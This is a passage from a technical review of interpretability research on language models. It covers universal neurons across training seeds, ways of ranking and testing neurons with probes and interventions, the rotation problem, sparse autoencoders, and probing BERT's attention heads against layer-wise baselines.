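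Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained from different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens of text through each copy and calculated correlations between all pairs of neurons. They also added a baseline that the 2018 and 2019 studies lacked. For each layer of the other models, they replaced the neurons with random mixtures of them and found the best match again. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the average difference:

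$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \left( \max_{j} \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_{j} \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m} \right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron, and $\bar{\rho}$ is the correlation with a random mixture. If two models shared directions but not individual neurons, the mixtures would correlate about as strongly as the neurons, and the excess would be close to zero.

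Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in medium-sized GPT-2 (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and 4.2% in small GPT-2. These models had the same architecture and training data as their copies, which made matches easier to find.

The recurring neurons are usually easy to interpret. They are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as we would expect of neurons that each detect one specific thing. For 18 of the 26 letters, the researchers found a neuron that responds to the letter and, less strongly, to tokens beginning with it. Others respond to position, negation, plurals, verb forms, medical text or places in Canada. Dalvi and colleagues had already found several of these properties in LSTMs.

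However, many recurring neurons are near duplicates, so there are fewer distinct shared properties than shared neurons. In one case, 105 neurons responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. Gurnee and colleagues see the low share of recurring neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour.

#### Changes during training

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five small GPT-2 models through training. At a threshold of 0.5, the share of recurring neurons rose from 4.7% after a quarter of training to 5.7% after three quarters. Changing the threshold made a larger difference. After three quarters of training, the share was 11.3% at a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. Over 80% of the recurring neurons still met the criterion at the next point measured.

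The shares are somewhat higher than the 4.2% that Gurnee and colleagues found, probably in part because Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold to each pair of models separately. A neuron with a match in only one other model could therefore count in that comparison.

They also found that zeroing the recurring neurons changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing the others, especially in the first layer. But they say the comparison removed "all non-universal neurons", which would be about 95% of the total, and report almost no effect. It seems unlikely that a model could lose nearly all its feed-forward neurons without harm, so the comparison group may have been much smaller. The result needs clarification before it can support the claim that recurring neurons are more important.

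#### Larger models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the comparison to models with up to about 30 billion parameters. They matched neurons between different model families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), which also differ in training data and tokenization. Two neurons count as a pair if each is the other's best match, however weak their correlation, so the counts aren't comparable with the percentages above.

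The number of matched neurons follows a power law, $|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha}$, where $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models and $\alpha$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. When $x$ grows tenfold, the number of matches grows roughly three to five times, so the fraction of neurons that match falls to between a third and a half of its previous value. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

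Dravid and colleagues explain this as features competing for limited capacity. Suppose the $r$-th most important feature of the data has importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. A network with $N$ neurons performs best when the most important features each have their own neuron and the rest are mixed together. In this model, the number of features with their own neuron grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, more slowly than the number of neurons. Mixed features are hard to match between networks because each network mixes them differently.

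The model also predicts that matched neurons become more selective as networks grow, which is consistent with measurements of Pythia models. In larger models, matched neurons affect narrower sets of output tokens and respond more often to code and mathematics, while unmatched neurons remain unselective. One matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B could pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages with an F1 of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript reached only 0.09 because it was active for other web code.

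## Testing a neuron ranking

Nobody knows in advance which of an encoder's 2,000 neurons carry a word's part of speech, so researchers test a neuron ranking indirectly. They keep or change the top-ranked neurons and measure the effect, either on a probe or on the network's own output. The ranking that does best on one kind of test may not be the best on the other.

### Masking and retraining

Dalvi and colleagues tested their label-based rankings in two ways. For the masking test, they left the trained probe as it was and set every activation to zero except those of the top or bottom neurons. For the retraining test, they trained a new probe that received only the selected neurons. These are the accuracies (%) for English POS tags in the translation model, where the probe scores 93.5% with all the neurons:

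| Neurons kept | Masking: top | Masking: bottom | Retraining: top | Retraining: bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| 15% | 78.3 | 17.9 | 90.5 | 84.8 |
| 20% | 84.1 | 21.5 | 91.2 | 87.2 |

Much of the 54-point gap in the first row follows from the way the ranking works. The method ranks neurons by the size of their weights in the probe, and masking then tests whether the same probe relies on the neurons with large weights. The bottom neurons have weights close to zero, so when only they are kept, the input has almost no effect on the probe's output. The resulting 15.8% is close to the 14.3% that Dalvi and colleagues measured on the same task with very strong penalties, which is presumably the score for giving every word the same tag.

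However, a new probe trained on the bottom tenth reaches 80.6%, so these 200 neurons contain a lot of information that the first probe did not use. The likely reason is redundancy. If two neurons are identical and the L1 penalty has put all the weight on one, the first probe fails when only the other is unmasked, but a new probe trained on that other neuron does just as well.

Redundancy explains only part of the difference between the tests. The original weights were fitted together, so the top neurons' weights may depend on corrections from neurons that masking removes. Retraining adjusts for this, which probably accounts for some of the rise from 69.8% to 89.1%.

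The retrained probes are therefore the fairer test. The top neurons still do better than the bottom ones, but only by 8.5 points at 10% and 4.0 points at 20%. Even the top 20% score just below the most-frequent-tag baseline, which reaches 91.6% without a network. The test also lacks a random selection of neurons, which would show whether the top neurons are unusually informative or the bottom ones unusually uninformative.

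### Do translation models spread information more widely?

Dalvi and colleagues also used retraining to compare translation models with language models. Averaged over four tagging tasks, retraining on the top tenth of the neurons gave scores 12.8 points higher than retraining on the bottom tenth for translation models, and 25.5 points higher for language models. They suggested that translation models distribute information more evenly, but warned that the difference could be due to architecture, because only their translation encoders were bidirectional.

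The architecture also affects how many neurons make up a tenth. In the translation encoder, it is 200 of 2,000. The paper doesn't give a total for the language models, but two layers of 500 dimensions in a single direction would make 1,000 neurons, so a tenth would be only 100. If so, the 10% results for translation should be compared with the 20% results for language models. The table shows the gap between top and bottom neurons, in percentage points:

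| Task | Translation, 10% | Language model, 10% | Language model, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| French POS | 16.3 | 21.9 | 10.4 |
| English POS | 8.5 | 23.4 | 10.2 |
| English semantic | 12.2 | 11.1 | 5.1 |
| German POS | 14.3 | 45.5 | 13.9 |
| Average | 12.8 | 25.5 | 9.9 |

With 200 neurons on each side, the language models have the smaller average gap, which reverses the conclusion. This comparison isn't entirely fair either, since the bottom 20% of a ranking includes higher-ranked neurons than the bottom 10%. The original average also depends heavily on German, and for semantic tags the language model has the smaller gap even at 10%. The claim remains open, and testing it properly would take two models with the same number of neurons and the same access to context.

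### Choosing neurons by performance

A ranking doesn't have to come from a probe's weights. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, suspected that weights are a fragile guide because they depend on correlations between neurons, on the neurons' variance and on the penalties. They proposed to select the neurons that give the best predictions. For a set of neurons $C$, let $h_C$ be the part of the hidden state that contains only those neurons. The goal is to find the set of at most $k$ neurons that makes the correct labels $v_n$ most probable on held-out words:

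$$C^\star = \underset{|C| \le k}{\mathrm{argmax}} \; \sum_{n} \log p(v_n \mid h_{n,C})$$

There are far too many sets of neurons to try them all. A greedy search is quicker. It starts with the best single neuron and keeps adding whichever neuron improves the predictions most. But an ordinary probe has to be retrained for every candidate set, so choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons would mean training around 38,400 probes for each property.

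Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided this with a probe based on the multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. For each value of a property, such as past or present tense, the probe estimates the mean $\mu_v$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$ of the hidden states of words with that value. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value:

$$p(v \mid h_C) = \frac{p(v)\, \mathcal{N}(h_C \mid \mu_{v,C}, \Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\, \mathcal{N}(h_C \mid \mu_{v',C}, \Sigma_{v',C})}$$

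To get a probe for a smaller set of neurons, one deletes the other neurons' entries from the mean and the covariance matrix, so the whole search requires only one round of training.

They applied the method to the last layer of multilingual BERT and to fastText word vectors in 36 languages. About 35 of BERT's 768 neurons were enough to capture most of the information the probe could find about a morphological property, compared with about 10 dimensions in fastText. In English, two BERT neurons largely separated present from past tense.

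To compare properties, they measured the share of the initial uncertainty about the label that the probe removes. With two dimensions, fastText averaged 0.306, about twice BERT's average, but the difference shrank to 0.053 with 50 dimensions. Accuracy would have been misleading. For Latin, the probe's accuracy was slightly over 65%, but always guessing the most common value gives 65%.

Neurons left out of a small sufficient set may still contain the information, because the search skips any neuron that duplicates those already chosen.

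The Gaussian probe's main weakness is that it assumes a normal distribution, which many neurons don't follow. Its estimates of information sometimes fell as the search added neurons, although an extra neuron can't reduce the true amount. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) compares a newer probe with the Gaussian one on random sets of BERT neurons. The better of the newer probe's two versions outperformed the Gaussian probe in only 50% of the experiments with 10 neurons but in 99% of those with 250, so the Gaussian probe is competitive mainly for small sets.

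### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

The two ways of ranking neurons use different probes, so an obvious experiment is to test each ranking with the other's probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that earlier studies tested each ranking with the same probe that produced it, so a high score could come from a good ranking or from a good probe.

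They separated the two in multilingual BERT, with nine languages, 13 morphological attributes and three layers, for a total of 156 combinations. Besides the linear and Gaussian rankings, they tested a simple one of their own called Probeless. It computes the average hidden state $q(z)$ for each value $z$ of an attribute and scores every neuron by how much the averages differ:

$$r = \sum_{z, z'} |q(z) - q(z')|$$

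For tense, this is the difference between a neuron's average activation on past forms and its average activation on present forms. They used each of the three rankings forwards and backwards, added a random ranking, and trained both kinds of probe on the top neurons from each of the seven.

In almost half of the combinations, the forward rankings beat the random ranking, which beat the reversed ones, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe with random neurons, or even the supposedly worst ones, beat the linear probe with its own best neurons. In other cases the opposite happened, and the Gaussian probe could even be less accurate than always guessing the most common value.

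Part of the Gaussian probe's success comes from memorisation. Its selectivity was lower than the linear probe's in every combination once the number of neurons passed a certain point. It did well with bad rankings in most of the part-of-speech combinations, where a probe can gain a lot by memorising function words.

A fair comparison of rankings keeps the probe fixed. When Antverg and Belinkov did this, the linear probe performed better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but better with its own for larger sets. This fits how the Gaussian method works. It selects the best single neuron first, but each later selection depends on the earlier ones, and the method may miss informative neurons whose activations aren't normally distributed.

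Each ranking usually does better than its reverse, so all of them have some value. But a probe's accuracy on the top neurons isn't enough to show which ranking is best.

### Information the model contains and information it uses

The second pitfall that Antverg and Belinkov describe is that a neuron may carry information that the model never uses, a problem that amnesic probing addresses for whole states. They therefore changed the top-ranked neurons inside BERT and examined the word it predicted. A successful change affects only the chosen attribute. If they intervene on tense, "makes" should become "made", whereas "make" or "prepared" would count as a failure. They measure the share of predictions that have the same dictionary form as the original word but a different value of the attribute.

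Setting neurons to zero worked badly. Removing about 400 neurons from layer 2, or 200 to 300 from layers 7 and 12, usually had no effect on the output. After 600 to 700 were removed, BERT mostly predicted nonsensical punctuation. In some cases, removing neurons from the bottom of a ranking even gave better results than removing them from the top.

Moving the neurons towards a different value was far more effective. To change an attribute from $z$ to $z'$, they updated each selected neuron $j$ as follows:

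$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\,\big(q(z')_j - q(z)_j\big)$$

The factor $\alpha_j$ is 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and decreases to 0 for the lowest. For Spanish gender in layer 2, changing 50 neurons chosen by Probeless caused errors in 49% of predictions, including 37% with the intended kind of error. Setting the same neurons to zero caused errors in 1% of predictions, with 0% of the intended kind.

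The next table compares the rankings in layer 12. Each cell gives the share of intended changes at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

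The Gaussian ranking, often the best for probing with small sets, does worst here. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless is best at finding neurons that the model uses. Across the same three attributes and layers 2, 7 and 12, Probeless needed the fewest neurons, or tied for the fewest, in all nine cases. But its share of intended changes was the highest in only five of them, and the linear ranking's was highest in the other four.

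The design of the test also favours Probeless. Probeless ranks neurons by the difference between the averages $q(z)$ and $q(z')$, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that same difference. Probeless therefore selects the neurons that the intervention can move furthest. This resembles the first pitfall, with an intervention in place of the probe. The objection applies less to the poor result for zeroing, because that result held for all the rankings.

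### Do the methods agree?

If no single test is neutral, agreement between methods might be evidence. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods on BERT and two related models. Three use a linear probe with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty, or both. The others are the Gaussian probe, Probeless and IoU, which measures how well a neuron's highest activations coincide with the words that have a given tag.

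They first showed that a probe's accuracy can reveal little about a neuron ranking unless it is compared with the accuracy from randomly chosen neurons. They trained a linear probe to recognise one POS tag at a time, with equally many positive and negative examples, so guessing would give 50%. With 30 randomly chosen BERT neurons, the average accuracy was 81%, and with 100 it was 92%. The best ranking reached 95% with 30 neurons and 98% with 100.

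Fan and colleagues then let the methods vote. They combined the six rankings, giving more weight to neurons near the top, and scored each method by its overlap with the others' combined list. These are the average scores for POS tags in BERT:

| Method | Agreement score |
|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.53 |
| Linear, both penalties | 0.51 |
| Linear, L1 penalty | 0.47 |
| IoU | 0.37 |
| Linear, L2 penalty | 0.36 |
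| Gaussian | 0.17 |
| Random | 0.02 |

Probeless trains no classifier, yet it shared up to 66% of its top neurons with Dalvi and colleagues' linear probe, which uses both penalties. This overlap is reassuring because the two methods work differently. The L2 version of the probe had the highest probe accuracy of the methods tested for it but a much lower agreement score, which again shows that the two tests measure different things.

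A good ranking can still have low agreement with the others. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can raise one another's agreement scores, and three of the six here differ only in their penalties. The Gaussian method is at a particular disadvantage because its search skips a neuron that adds nothing to those already chosen. Probeless scores each neuron separately and can place ten near-duplicates at the top, so the two lists would differ even if both methods worked perfectly.

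### Is a single neuron the right unit?

All of these tests assume that single neurons are meaningful units. A linear probe can't confirm this, because its accuracy doesn't depend on which axes describe the hidden state.

Suppose that a probe computes a noun score of $4z_1 + z_2$ from two neurons. Neuron 1 has the larger weight and ranks first. Now rotate the space by 45 degrees, so that the activations become

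$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A probe with the weights $3/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$ gives every word the same score as before. For a word with activations of 0.5 and 0.3, the numbers are:

| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.14 and 0.57 |
| Probe weights | 4 and 1 | 2.12 and 3.54 |
| Noun score | 2.3 | 2.3 |
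| Top-ranked neuron | 1 | 2 |
| L1 penalty | 5 | 5.66 |
| L2 penalty | 17 | 17 |

The same holds for any rotation matrix $R$, since $(R\theta) \cdot (Rz) = \theta \cdot z$. The best unpenalised probe is equally accurate on every choice of axes, but the ranking can change completely. An L2 penalty doesn't help, because rotation leaves it unchanged. An L1 penalty does favour some axes over others, but this is a property of the probe and isn't evidence about the network.

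#### LSTM gates and the transformer's main vector

Whether the axes matter to the network depends on its architecture. They matter in an LSTM because its gates multiply each dimension separately. Suppose the forget gate keeps dimension 1 of the memory and erases dimension 2. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same operation would replace each new dimension with the average of both, which multiplying entry by entry can't do. An LSTM therefore can't simply work on rotated axes. This favors using separate dimensions for information that must be held for different lengths of time.

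A transformer has a main vector for each word, called the residual stream, which runs through all the layers. Each attention or feed-forward block reads this vector through weight matrices and adds its output back. Rotating the vector changes nothing as long as the matrices rotate with it:

$$W h = (W R^\top)(R h)$$

The blocks would compute the same results on any axes, but some axes may still acquire a special role because BERT's normalisation steps rescale each dimension separately and the Adam optimiser treats each weight separately during training. Units inside the feed-forward blocks are closer to LSTM neurons because of their activation functions.

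Rankings of LSTM neurons are therefore better justified than rankings of BERT's hidden-state dimensions, which Antverg and Belinkov, Fan and colleagues, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used. But even an axis with a special role need not represent a single property. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a broad review of the field, argues that single neurons are a poor way to divide up a network because many of them respond to several unrelated things.

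#### Sparse autoencoders

One explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, as long as only a few features are active at a time. The directions then can't all line up with individual neurons.

Sparse autoencoders try to recover these directions. In a common version, a small network turns a hidden state $h$ into a much longer vector $f$ and then reconstructs the state from it:

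$$f = \max(0,\, W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training penalises the reconstruction error and the size of the entries in $f$, so that most entries are zero for any given word. Each entry, called a latent, corresponds to one direction in the original space. Rotating the hidden states would rotate these directions but leave the latents' values unchanged. A ranking of latents would therefore avoid the problem in the two-neuron example.

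Sparse autoencoders also have major limitations, as Sharkey and colleagues explain. When researchers replaced hidden states in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. The latents also depend on the autoencoder's training data. For example, autoencoders trained on chat data have good latents for refusing harmful requests, which those trained on general text tend to lack. Latents are better candidates than neurons for some properties, but ranking them would still require the same controls.

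### Tests on the model's own behaviour

The most direct way to test a claim about neurons is to change them and measure the effect on a specific ability of the model. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) studied how an LSTM makes a verb agree with a distant subject. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the model has to retain the plural number of "keys" while it processes the singular noun "cabinet".

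They found that two "number units" largely handle this long-distance information. Other units, which they had separately shown to track sentence structure, partly control the number units. A follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), reports that the activation of one of these syntax units follows the link between the main subject and its verb across various constructions, so the unit could signal when to store the number and when to release it.

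This result explains more than a ranking can. It identifies particular neurons, what they store, and what controls them.

#### The top 1% of units in seven language models

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) extended such tests to 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs for each phenomenon, where one sentence is grammatical and the other contains a small error. The model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

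For each phenomenon, they used half of the sentence pairs to find the 1% of units whose activation sizes were most clearly larger for grammatical sentences than for ungrammatical ones. They set these units to zero and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for a random 1% of units. The average drop was 20.9 points for Gemma, 12.7 for Mistral, between 3.9 and 5.5 for four other models, and only 0.8 for DeepSeek, where the effects were inconsistent.

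The selection was stable. Sets of units chosen separately from each half of the data overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. Yet phenomena with higher overlap did not have significantly larger drops in accuracy. A method can therefore select the same units consistently even if those units are not especially important for the task.

Units for different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement, overlapped by 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues take this as evidence that the models treat agreement as a category. The result is less clear-cut because, in one of their controls, units that responded to a change of noun or verb without any grammatical error still overlapped with the agreement units by 13%.

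The units in the main experiment are dimensions of the residual stream, so the rotation argument applies. Kryvosheieva and colleagues note that other directions might reveal structure that these axes don't. The drop is larger than with random units, which shows that some axes matter more than others for grammar, but it can't show that they are the best units for describing it.

#### Neurons for word classes in Llama 3

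Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons that influence the class of the next word. They studied the 458,752 feed-forward units of Llama-3-8B. They gave the model unfinished sentences whose next word was clearly a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, and used gradients to estimate how much each unit contributed to the prediction. They kept the units that were often influential and whose influence varied significantly with word class.

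This left 5,228 units, or 1.1% of the total. Saki Norouzi and colleagues disabled all of them at once and counted how often the predicted next word changed its class. The table gives the percentage of changed predictions for each original class:

| Disabled units | Adjectives | Verbs | Adverbs | Nouns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 59.2 | 46.3 | 37.0 | 22.3 | 41.2 |
| Random | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

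The selected units clearly matter, but the random control is too weak to show that they are specific to word class. The first selection step favours units that strongly influence the predicted next word, while most random units have little influence on anything. Disabling thousands of influential units could disrupt the prediction in general, and a badly disrupted prediction would often belong to a different word class. A better control would disable units that are equally influential but unrelated to word class.

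#### A control with equal damage

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) used a control of this kind in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, a study of feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. In these models, a neuron's activation function still produces a small output when its input is negative. Kong and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose input values differed most from a normal distribution, and set only their negative input values to zero.

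This small change sharply reduced accuracy on BLiMP and on a second grammar test, while changing a random 1% of neurons did not. As a stricter control, Kong and colleagues applied the same change to the neurons closest to a normal distribution, adding more neurons until perplexity had risen as much as it did with the first change. This took about 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. The models now predicted text equally badly overall, but their grammar remained largely intact.

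The pattern was reversed on eight tests of reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension. In Llama, the error rate rose by about 11 points with the control neurons and by about 4 with the selected 1%. TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, was the only exception. Together, the two results rule out general damage as the explanation for the loss of grammar. The selection used only the shape of each neuron's distribution, without grammatical labels.

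Grammatical behaviour may also depend on units other than feed-forward neurons. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), Issam, Semerci and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on English and one of 15 other languages. They placed a translation in the other language before an English sentence and measured how this affected the model's preference for grammatical English. When they removed different kinds of units, they found that attention units in the deep layers, rather than feed-forward units, were responsible for the influence of one language on the other.

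## Probing attention heads

### From layers and neurons to heads

Jo and Myaeng cite the three studies as earlier work on layers and neurons, but don't base their choice to study attention heads on those results. They say they chose heads because heads are peculiar to transformers, and little was known about how transformers process linguistic properties. They also hoped to find the heads that "store" a property and use them to improve performance on other tasks.

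The earlier findings support a stronger case for probing attention heads than the one Jo and Myaeng make. In the networks that Belinkov et al. (2017) and Peters et al. (2018) compared, the best layer for a property was often not the last. Probes retrained on a tenth of the translation encoder's neurons showed that a small part of a layer's state can hold much of the information about a property. But Dalvi and colleagues studied only LSTMs and left transformers to later work. Looking inside a transformer's layers requires a unit smaller than a layer, and the architecture already has one in the attention head. Jo and Myaeng state only the first of these points, as a hypothesis that the last layer may not be the best source of linguistic information.

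### Why a head is a better-defined unit than a neuron

Let $X$ be the matrix of a layer's input vectors, with one row per word. Head $i$ computes

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_Q^i)(XW_K^i)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) X W_V^i$$

The softmax produces the attention weights. The matrix $W_V^i$ maps each input vector to a shorter "value" vector, and the head outputs the weighted average of these value vectors. An output matrix $W_O^i$ then maps the head output (64 dimensions in BERT) back to the width of the layer, and the layer sums the results of all its heads.

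Now take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $N$, multiply $W_V^i$ by it and compensate in the output matrix:

$$(\mathrm{head}_i\, N)(N^{-1} W_O^i) = \mathrm{head}_i\, W_O^i$$

All 64 numbers in the head output can change without changing what the model computes, so no individual number, such as the 37th, has a fixed meaning. This is a more extreme form of the rotation problem for neurons, since $N$ can stretch and skew the axes as well as rotate them. But $N$ can't move information from one head to another, because each head has its own attention weights.

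In *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) prove that two sets of attention weights compute the same function for every input only if reordering the heads and changing the axes inside each head turns one set into the other. The theorem assumes that the matrix products inside each head have full rank and that no two heads in a layer compute the same attention scores. Both assumptions nearly always hold in practice.

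An unregularized linear probe has a well-defined accuracy on a head's whole output, but it does not give a well-defined ranking of the output's 64 dimensions.

The division into heads is still not always unique. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that one head can be split into two with the same attention weights, if one produces a share $\alpha$ of the original output and the other produces $1-\alpha$. Tran and colleagues exclude this case by assuming distinct attention scores. Their theorem also does not cover linguistic function, so a head may serve several grammatical purposes or share one with other heads.

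The argument carries over to current models with small changes. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, restrict the possible changes of axes in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ but not in $W_V$ and $W_O$. Where a group of heads shares keys and values, a compensating change has to apply to the whole group.

### Ten tasks and seven encoders

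Jo and Myaeng examined GPT, GPT-2, two sizes of BERT and three sizes of ELECTRA, an encoder that learns to detect replaced words. The smallest has 48 heads and the largest have 384. For each encoder and each linguistic property, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run labelled sentences through the frozen encoder and record every head output at one position. For BERT and ELECTRA, this is a special marker at the start of the sentence; for the GPT models, it is the last token.
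2. Train a separate logistic regression on each head's 64 numbers to predict the label.
3. Draw a heat map of the accuracies, with one row per layer and one cell per head.
4. Take the heads with the highest validation accuracy, as many as there are in one layer, and join their outputs. For the base version of BERT, this gives 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, the same width as a hidden state.
5. Train a new logistic regression on the joined vector and compare it with probes on the hidden states of single layers.

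The ten properties come from Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*. They belong to the whole sentence rather than to a word, and each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. These are the accuracies (%) for BERT-base:

| Task | What the probe predicts | Last layer | Best layer | Top 12 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | number of words, in six ranges | 58.0 | 87.8 | 95.0 |
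| Word content | which of 1,000 words occurs | 25.2 | 25.2 | 73.1 |
| Tree depth | depth of the syntax tree, from 5 to 12 | 29.8 | 31.7 | 38.3 |
| Top phrases | sequence of top-level phrases, in 20 classes | 69.8 | 74.7 | 84.2 |
| Swapped words | whether two neighbours have changed places | 78.1 | 78.1 | 88.3 |
| Tense | tense of the main verb | 86.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Subject number | singular or plural | 82.0 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
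| Object number | singular or plural | 75.4 | 75.4 | 83.4 |
| Odd word | whether a noun or verb is out of place | 59.6 | 59.6 | 65.1 |
| Swapped clauses | whether two clauses have changed places | 65.5 | 65.9 | 74.6 |

An example of an odd word is "spoonful" in "if it was real or a spoonful", where the original sentence had "ploy".

The joined heads beat the best layer on every task. The same is true for BERT-large and the two GPT models, except that GPT's best layer is 0.2 points better on length. Jo and Myaeng report a median gain of 19.22% over the best layer, but this figure matches the relative gains over the last layer in their results. The median gain over the best layer is about 11.5%.

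Some of the tasks need less linguistic structure than their names suggest. Conneau and colleagues kept the target verbs and nouns in the test sentences out of the training sentences, so a probe can't memorise them. But it can infer the answer from other words in the sentence. In 95.2% of the test sentences for tense, the main verb has the same tense as most verbs in the sentence, and an average of static word vectors does very well.

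#### What the heat maps show

In the heat maps, the best heads for length and tree depth are in the lower layers, the best for subject number and swapped clauses are in the middle layers, and the best for swapped words and odd words are in the upper layers. Jo and Myaeng conclude that processing moves from syntax in the lower layers to semantics in the upper ones.

This conclusion depends on how they classify the tasks, which they do in two ways. When they discuss the heat maps, they call subject number and swapped clauses "more or less syntactic" and swapped words "more semantic". Later in the paper, they count swapped words as syntactic and the other two as semantic, as Conneau and colleagues do. With the second grouping, the heat maps no longer show a clear order, since a syntactic task peaks near the top and two semantic ones peak in the middle.

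Jo and Myaeng use the second grouping to compute an average syntactic score and an average semantic score for each head. Because the two scores rise together, the researchers infer that heads handle both kinds of information in a balanced way. A simpler explanation is that some heads pass more information of every kind to the marker than others. A head that contributes almost nothing at that position would score low on both averages, whatever it does elsewhere in the sentence.

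The heat maps also differ between models. Many heads do well on subject number in the GPT models, but only a few do in BERT. The heat map for ELECTRA's large version looks quite unlike those for its two smaller versions, despite the same training task. Differences between GPT and BERT are hard to interpret because the probes receive the last token for GPT and a dedicated marker for BERT.

#### Smaller gains after fine-tuning

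Jo and Myaeng then tested whether the selected heads help on practical tasks: paraphrase detection, sentence similarity and sentiment. For these tasks, they trained the encoder together with the classifier. The table gives the median of five runs, for the last layer and then for the top heads.

| Task and measure | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, F1 | 88.0 / 88.9 | 89.3 / 91.4 |
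| Paraphrase, accuracy | 82.4 / 84.6 | 84.6 / 87.7 |
| Similarity, Pearson | 88.2 / 88.6 | 89.5 / 89.4 |
| Similarity, Spearman | 87.9 / 88.3 | 89.1 / 88.7 |
| Sentiment, accuracy | 92.9 / 93.1 | 94.0 / 94.5 |

They report average gains of 0.82 points for BERT-base and 1.04 for BERT-large. The BERT-large gain comes entirely from paraphrase detection, which counts twice in the average and has only about 4,100 training pairs. The other three differences for BERT-large cancel out.

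Fine-tuning mostly strengthened the heads that were already good at a task and left the overall pattern of the heat map in place. Jo and Myaeng suggest that connecting the classifier directly to those heads gives them a clearer training signal. This could explain a small gain even if the heads contained no more information than the last layer.

### Are the heads really better than the layers?

The comparison favors the heads because the top 12 can come from any of BERT's layers, while each hidden state comes from only one. A fairer baseline would also draw on several layers, such as an average with learned layer weights or 768 neurons selected from the whole network. In *SBERT-WK*, Wang and Kuo (2020) combine information from BERT's layers into a sentence vector and test it on ten sentence-level probing tasks. Jo and Myaeng compare their heads only with single layers, so their results can't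 separate the benefit of choosing heads from the benefit of combining layers.

The probe may matter even more. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran the same ten tasks on every layer of BERT-base, using the same marker and software toolkit. They also tested a copy of BERT with random weights. The next table compares their best layer with the top 12 heads. Its last column gives the untrained copy's accuracy at that layer.

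| Task | Top 12 heads, Jo and Myaeng (%) | Best layer, Jawahar and colleagues (%) | Same layer, untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 95.0 | 96.2 | 92.3 |
| Word content | 73.1 | 69.8 | 0.2 |
| Tree depth | 38.3 | 41.3 | 28.3 |
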